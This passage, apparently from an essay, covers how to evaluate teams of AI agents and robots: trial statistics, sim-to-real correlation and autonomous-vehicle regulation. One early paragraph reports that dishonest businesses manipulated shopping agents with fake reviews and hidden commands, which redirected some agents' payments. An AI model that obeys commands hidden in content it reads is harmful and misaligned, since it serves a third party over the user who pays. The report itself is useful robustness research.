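All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. By accepting the first proposal, the customer loses only the difference in price if it meets every need, but the entire payment if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer search results worsen outcomes partly because agents contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early proposal from one of them.

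Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. If a thousand shoppers used agents running on the same vulnerable model, the same sentence could mislead all of those agents, a common-cause failure.

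These results come from 2025 models in a market where nobody learned from experience. Newer models may resist manipulation better, but in a real market dishonest businesses would also keep trying new tricks.

### 950 agents and an enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*, published on September 23, 2026, describes a result from about 950 Claude agents working on real data. In a 21-hour search of DNA databases, the agents found an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeated stretches of DNA resembling those in CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Anthropic writes that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The enzyme system's function is still unknown.

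Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that Anthropic's "Claude-led" discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team had been studying the enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's response, which The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), was that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

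The Copenhagen work makes the discovery less original, but if experts had spent four years on the same enzymes, the agents had probably found a real pattern worth studying. It is less clear how much the agents had to coordinate. A database search can be divided into parts that need little communication, so a group of 950 can be useful without much teamwork. Kim and colleagues' estimates for closely coordinated teams are much less encouraging, at about 157 turns for only ten agents.

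Real databases can also be difficult for agents to use. Luebbert and her colleagues asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers gave the agents a program that retrieves the data in a fixed way. The program made the database easier for agents to use, much as floor codes make a warehouse easier for robots to navigate. These agents worked alone, but a team would have the same problem, and one bad retrieval could mislead every agent that used the data.

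### Does it help if a program can check the results?

One explanation for this mixed record is that agents do best when a program can check their results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

A reliable check is especially useful to a large team, because many agents can try the same problem and the team can keep any answer that passes. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Without a check, someone has to choose among the 50 answers, and a random choice has only a 5% chance of being right. The advantage is smaller if all the agents run on the same model and fail at the same step.

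Some of Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Teams whose agents checked one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial research, where the outputs were often numbers that were easier to verify.

But teams didn't always beat a single agent, even when the results could be checked. Software tests can check a repair, yet every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified. In the crafting game, it is obvious whether the agents have made the item, and teams did far worse there. In Yang and Shi's experiment, a program could compare the final database with the correct one, but the agents couldn't see that comparison while they worked.

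Agents can also do useful research when checking is slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a campaign in which Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins with minimal human involvement. In laboratory tests, which no program could replace, more than 20% of the designs across 15 targets worked, though the success rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. The campaign may not have involved a team of agents.

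Kapoor and colleagues' distinction concerns how well AI performs, not whether several agents do better than one. A good software test helps both a single agent and a team. The choice between them seems to depend more on whether the work divides into separate parts. Divisibility explains the contrast between financial research and crafting, but not the small loss in software repair, which Kim and colleagues also consider divisible. They attribute that loss to single agents already being good at the task. The evidence for either explanation is limited, since there are only six benchmarks and one large gain.

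Automatic checks also cover only what someone thought to test, so a program can pass every test and still be useless for a job the tests leave out. In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues stressed the importance of independent evaluation for claims like Google's (*Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*). For an operating system, that would mean people outside the company installing it on their own computers and using it for ordinary work.

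## What a test before deployment can establish

Robot trials can leave out just as much as automatic software checks do. Suppose a developer tests eight robots that deliver supplies in a hospital, and they complete 20 runs out of 20 on two of its floors. That result could support four different claims, each of which depends on something besides the score:

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
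| The team worked in these 20 runs | The developer defined success in advance and counted every run |
| It will work in similar runs | The 20 runs are a random, independent sample of such runs, and the team stays the same |
| It works better than another team | Both teams faced the same conditions, and the difference is too large to be luck |
| It will work throughout the hospital | The runs covered the hospital's conditions in roughly the right proportions |

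Even the claim about the 20 runs can be false. If a robot fails to start and the developer reboots it and begins again, someone has to decide whether that counts as a failed run. A developer who decides afterward can easily find reasons to discard bad runs.

A team can outperform another and still be too unreliable to use. A thousand more runs on the same two floors would provide almost no evidence of how well a team would perform in the elevators or the emergency department.

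### What 20 successes rule out

If a team fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs in a row. Worse teams have a smaller chance, so 20 successes rule out failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. In general, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is:

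p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A team of robots that completes 20 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a hospital that makes 50 deliveries a day would see about seven failures a day. A single failure in the 20 runs raises the limit to about 22%.

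Comparing two teams takes even more runs. Suppose teams A and B each attempt 20 runs, with the same starting conditions for both teams in each run, and A succeeds in 16 and B in 12. Both succeed in 11 runs and both fail in three, so their results differ in only six. A succeeds in five of those and B in one. If the teams were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time.

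If two teams' true success rates were 80% and 60%, a developer who tested them separately would need about 80 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that researchers typically compare robot policies with only 20 to 30 real trials, which they warn is too few for statistically significant conclusions.

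### Why eight robots are not eight trials

If all eight robots reach their destinations in ten runs, the developer has 80 successful trips. But the robots in a run share a building, a radio network and one another's mistakes, so their results tend to go together. With m runs of k robots and a correlation of ρ between robots in the same run, the trips carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

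n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of trips in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 trips provide about as much information as 18 independent trips. Adding robots barely helps, because ten runs with a thousand robots each would still be equivalent to only about 20 independent trips.

The correlation between trips can't be estimated from a record without failures. The cautious choice is then to count the ten runs instead of the 80 trips, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, compared with 4% if the trips were independent.

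Runs at the same site share floors and lighting, so they can succeed or fail together. If the correlation between runs at one site is 0.3, 100 runs give about as much information as 15 independent runs when the developer makes 20 at each of five sites, and as much as about 45 when the developer makes five at each of 20 sites. Similarly, testing a language-model agent five times on each of 20 tasks gives less information than testing it once on each of 100 tasks.

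These limits apply only to the conditions sampled. If a tenth of deliveries happen during visiting hours and all 20 test runs took place at night, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 23%. Ten thousand more successful night runs would reduce that only to about 10%, because every delivery during visiting hours could still fail.

### Does the simulator predict reality?

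Developers can easily simulate thousands of runs, but more runs only make them more certain of what happens in the simulator. To find out whether the simulator predicts real performance, they can use paired trials, in which the same policy starts from the same conditions in simulation and on real robots. Repeating this with several policies shows whether the simulated scores are close to the real ones, whether the two rise and fall together, and whether they rank the policies in the same order.

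If a simulator scores every policy 20 points too low, its scores correlate perfectly with real performance and rank the policies correctly, but every forecast is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a low correlation is a serious problem even when policies from the simulator do well in reality, because the developer can't tell whether the next improvement in simulation will help in reality.

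Ranking errors also differ in how much they cost. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, find the other policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in score among them (or zero if there are none). Then average over all the policies. Here are two invented simulators:

| | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
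|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Policy B | 75% | 72% | 35% |
| Policy C | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Mean maximum rank violation | – | 3 points | 30 points |

X and Y each put one pair in the wrong order. But a developer who trusted X would choose B over A and lose 5 points, while one who trusted Y to choose between B and C would lose 45.

Recent studies of this kind mostly use robot arms whose policies turn camera images into movements. Some of the simulators are neural networks that predict what the cameras would see next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), such a simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a Google policy across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but its predicted success rates were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its simulated results and a real-robot leaderboard of eight policies.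 Agreement improved with more numerous and varied trials.

*DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a simulator with no predictive value would rank them correctly on a given task one time in six. *DREAM*'s simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, whereas in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. Developers therefore have no standard correction to apply to a new simulator.

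*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) made a broader comparison, with less encouraging results. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 runs in three existing simulators and 1,115 real runs, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of instructions and the objects. The rank correlation between simulated and real results, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. For one simulator, the correlation was 0 when the scene's appearance changed and 1 when the wording changed.

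Some of this disagreement could be noise in the real ranking, since each policy had only about 45 real runs for each kind of change. I'd still trust this comparison more than the near-perfect correlations as a guide to what an ordinary user will get, because the study behind it didn't introduce its own simulator.

 

In the simulator that ranked policies most accurately, policies also failed for the same reasons as in reality. On real robots, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by new layouts. The best simulator reproduced that order, while in another, new layouts had the largest effect. A little extra training in the best simulator raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, but the researchers warn that too much can hide how poorly a policy performs when conditions change.

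If paired trials are too expensive, a developer can feed a real robot's recorded commands to the simulator and measure how far the simulated path departs from the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues call this offline replay error and treat a high value as a strong sign of a large reality gap. A low value is less reassuring for a team of robots, because in a replay they follow recorded commands instead of reacting to one another.

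### Which team measures carry over

Results from single arms may not apply to teams, as the chase in the Robotarium showed. Sklar, Ozgelen and colleagues, in *On Transfer from Multiagent to Multi-Robot Systems*, made the comparison with three small tracked robots in an arena with six rooms and a hallway. The robots divided up three or eight places to visit through an auction. They started either together in one room or spread out. The same control software ran the real robots and the simulated ones, with five runs of each condition:

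| | Time to finish, real | Time to finish, simulated | Avoided collisions, real | Avoided collisions, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, 3 places | 90 | 272 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Together, 8 places | 168 | 458 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Spread out, 3 places | 59 | 221 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Spread out, 8 places | 75 | 240 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The simulated times were far too long because nobody had matched the simulated robots' speed to the real robots' speed. But the simulator put the four conditions in the right order and correctly predicted that starting together would cause several times as many near collisions. That is useful for deciding where the robots should start.

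The simulation was worse at predicting how long robots would wait. Simulated robots spent four to seven times as long avoiding one another as real ones did, mostly because they moved so slowly. When robots started spread out, having more places to visit increased idle time in reality and reduced it in simulation, but the real runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Sklar and colleagues rescaled the simulated results to fit the range of the real ones so that they could compare patterns instead of raw numbers. They then checked whether each simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real average. Time to finish passed in all four conditions. Idle time, delay and avoided collisions each passed in three, the time needed to allocate tasks in two, and travel speed in only one.

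The stretching requires the real results, so this isn't a forecast. The check is also strict on measures that barely vary. Raw allocation times differed by less than 20% between simulation and reality, which is close enough for most purposes, but they failed the check half the time. Overhead cameras tracked the real robots, so the study covers only the sim-to-real gap.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

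A biased simulator can still be useful if the developer measures the bias. The method of Badithela and colleagues, called SureSim, combines many simulated runs with a smaller number of paired trials. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

real success rate ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose a robot team succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 separate paired trials, the team succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times with real robots. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 12 percentage points in these trials, so the corrected estimate is 58%.

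The correction removes the average bias however bad the simulator is, but it makes the estimate more certain only if the simulator usually predicts individual trials correctly. If it mispredicted ten of the 50, the standard error falls from 6.9 points with real trials alone to 6.3, about what 61 real trials would give. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials in their experiments with robot arms, but they also show a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

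The paired trials must also be a random sample of the conditions the developer cares about, because fifty trials in the laboratory correct the simulator's forecast only for laboratory conditions.

### A limit on the sim-to-real gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the simulator's errors directly. They put a robot in a random position, give it a random command, and compare where it is a moment later with where the simulator predicted it would be. After N such measurements, they take the largest error. The confidence that this error is at least as large as the error in a fraction 1 − ε of all cases is:

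1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With 59 randomly chosen measurements, there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of all cases have errors no larger than the largest one measured. If more than 5% of cases had larger errors, 59 random measurements would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to runs without a failure.

Akella and colleagues used 600 measurements on the Robotarium to estimate a limit on the simulator's error that would hold in 99.5% of cases. They added random errors up to that limit to every step of the simulation and looked for a controller that still reached its goal without hitting anything. The controller they chose succeeded in all 40 randomized runs on the real arena, where it had to avoid fixed obstacles and three moving ones. A four-legged robot also succeeded in all ten of its runs.

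This is an efficient way to use real robots, since each measurement takes only seconds. But the limit applies to one short step, and a run may have 200 of them. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, about 63% of runs will exceed it at least once. Most of these errors won't cause a crash, but the 99.5% is the chance that a single step stays within the limit, not the chance that a run succeeds.

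Persistent errors are a bigger worry because they add up. A worn wheel, for example, pulls the robot the same way every time, whereas the simulated errors point in a new random direction at each step and partly cancel out.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the developer sampled. It doesn't cover wet grass if the robots were measured on the Robotarium's level floor, or collisions with teammates if each robot was measured alone. A developer can include the effects of teamwork by sampling whole missions instead of single steps, though this takes much longer. If the team runs 59 random missions both in simulation and on the real site, the developer can be 95% confident that in at least 95% of such missions, the delay relative to the simulator will be no larger than the largest one observed.

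### A staged test

A developer can add difficulties in stages, so that cheap tests catch most faults before expensive ones begin:

| Stage | What the developer does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with faults | Drops messages in bursts, varies timing, adds a second simulator | Reliance on perfect links or on one simulator's quirks |
| Arena with less help | Turns off overhead tracking and central control | Poor positioning, hidden reliance on the server |
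| Solo field runs | Sends out one robot at a time | The individual part of the gap |
| Team field runs | Sends all the robots over the same ground | The coordination part of the gap |
| Deliberate faults | Cuts links, removes a robot, brings in an unfamiliar partner | Whether the team recovers |
| Unseen sites | Lets someone else choose the places | Tuning to familiar sites |
| Limited service | Runs a small fleet at restricted times | How people respond over weeks |

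Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, propose testing single robot arms on tasks that progress from single motions to long jobs that require memory. The tester varies one kind of condition at a time, such as lighting or camera position, which makes it easier to tell what caused a drop in performance. They give no results for the proposal.

Cutting communication links for half a second is too easy a test, because CSIRO's robots lost contact with their base for up to ten minutes. A realistic test has to cut links for at least that long. It should also cut them at the worst moments, such as when two robots are about to enter the same doorway.

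When testers remove a robot from the team, they should try both carrying it away and leaving it stopped in a corridor. The other robots have to cover its work in either case, but they also have to get past a stopped robot. Testers should sometimes remove the only robot that can do a particular job.

Unfamiliar partners could include a robot from a separate training run, one running last month's software, and a person who hasn't read the instructions. For language-model agents, the tester could change the model that plays the customer, remove an agent halfway through the task, or leave an important detail out of a handoff.

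An unseen site can serve as a fair test only once. After the developers have studied a failure there and changed the software, they need a new site to find out whether the change works in general or only at the first one.

The number of runs needed to test every combination of faults grows quickly. Four faults that can each be on or off make 16 combinations, and 59 runs of each would take 944 runs. Testing normal conditions and each fault separately would take 295. A sensible compromise is to add the combinations that a single event could cause, such as a power cut that darkens a building, disables its radio network and fills its corridors with people.

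Triggering faults deliberately is also the fastest way to study shared failures, which a month-long trial would probably miss. A developer can trigger one in an afternoon and observe how the fleet responds, but this doesn't measure how often the fault will occur.

### What a report should disclose

"The team succeeded in 90% of trials" could describe very different results. A more useful report might read: "We attempted 22 runs at four sites the customer chose. Two never started because of a flat battery, and we count them as failures. The team completed 18 of the other 20, but a person took control in three of those 18. Communication links stayed up throughout. We changed the software after the ninth run."

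From that, a reader can tell that the team completed 15 of 22 runs without help, that nobody tested lost links, and that the first nine runs used a different version of the software. The report should also state how many robots took part, what help the site provided and whether the partners were familiar. If it lists each run's result, site and date, readers can account for clustering on their own.

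How runs failed matters as well as how many failed. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness and in how dangerous their failures are. For example, a delivery robot that stops in a side room and one that blocks a fire exit each count as one failure, but blocking the exit is more dangerous.

Readers can easily overlook that the reported runs may have been selected from a larger set. Sklar and colleagues describe their five runs per condition as "representative", which suggests that there were others. This may be harmless, but a reader needs the complete record to estimate reliability.

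### What official rules ask for

California already requires companies to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy ones 500,000. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case.

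The mileage requirement can exclude only very bad systems. If a company's cars drive 100,000 miles without a serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as one every 33,000 miles at 95% confidence. The requirement also counts total miles regardless of fleet size, so a company could meet it with 20 cars without discovering that a much larger fleet would overwhelm its remote staff. Finding such problems before deployment therefore depends largely on how thoroughly the safety case covers the whole fleet.

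The rules handle change better. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) reports that a company must modify its permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. The company may then need to drive more test miles and add evidence to its safety case, which makes sense because old trials don't cover new conditions.

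The DMV can also restrict a service after approving it. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo from freeways because its cars posed an "imminent hazard". Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, so even a large mileage can leave an uncommon condition, such as a closed lane, poorly tested.

The United States has had no uniform way to assess automated driving, according to an entry in the federal government's Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules. In that entry, the government scheduled an early request for public comment for October 2026 and envisions objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. In September, the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National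 AV Strategy*). Tests of specific skills could assess driving in work zones much more efficiently than accumulating miles, but a test of one car would miss failures that affect a fleet.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt, which is more than most testbeds offer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework for AI systems in general, published the same month, recommends that developers measure performance in conditions similar to those of use and document how far their results generalize. Neither document sets a number of trials, so developers still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

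### Is field testing too much to ask?

There is a good case against requiring field tests before deployment. Someone has to set up and score every real run, and nobody can repeat one exactly. An untested policy can damage the robot or injure people, and testers cannot arrange some conditions, such as an earthquake. A strict requirement would also favor rich companies over people like Dynamo's lone developer, who won DARPA's virtual final without owning a robot. Simulation takes far fewer resources. *RoboWorld* needed only 100 hours on a graphics processor to reproduce a leaderboard of eight policies.

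These are good reasons to start in simulation, but they don't show that a developer can skip real trials. The leaderboard's real trials made it possible to check *RoboWorld*. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed, but a developer who would otherwise need 100 would still need 75 to 80.

Tests with real robots can begin before a full team operates among the public. A developer can measure a robot's response to random commands on an empty lot, or send up one drone to check the wind. Safety drivers and closed sites reduce the danger further. If a test is too dangerous even with these precautions, deploying without them is hard to justify, because the first customers would become test subjects.

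The objection is stronger when nobody can visit the site in advance, as on another planet or inside a damaged reactor, or when a delay would cause deaths. Rescuers at a collapsed building might reasonably send in robots that have never operated in rubble if the worst likely outcome is losing the robots. They would have less reason to do so if a stuck robot could block the only way in.
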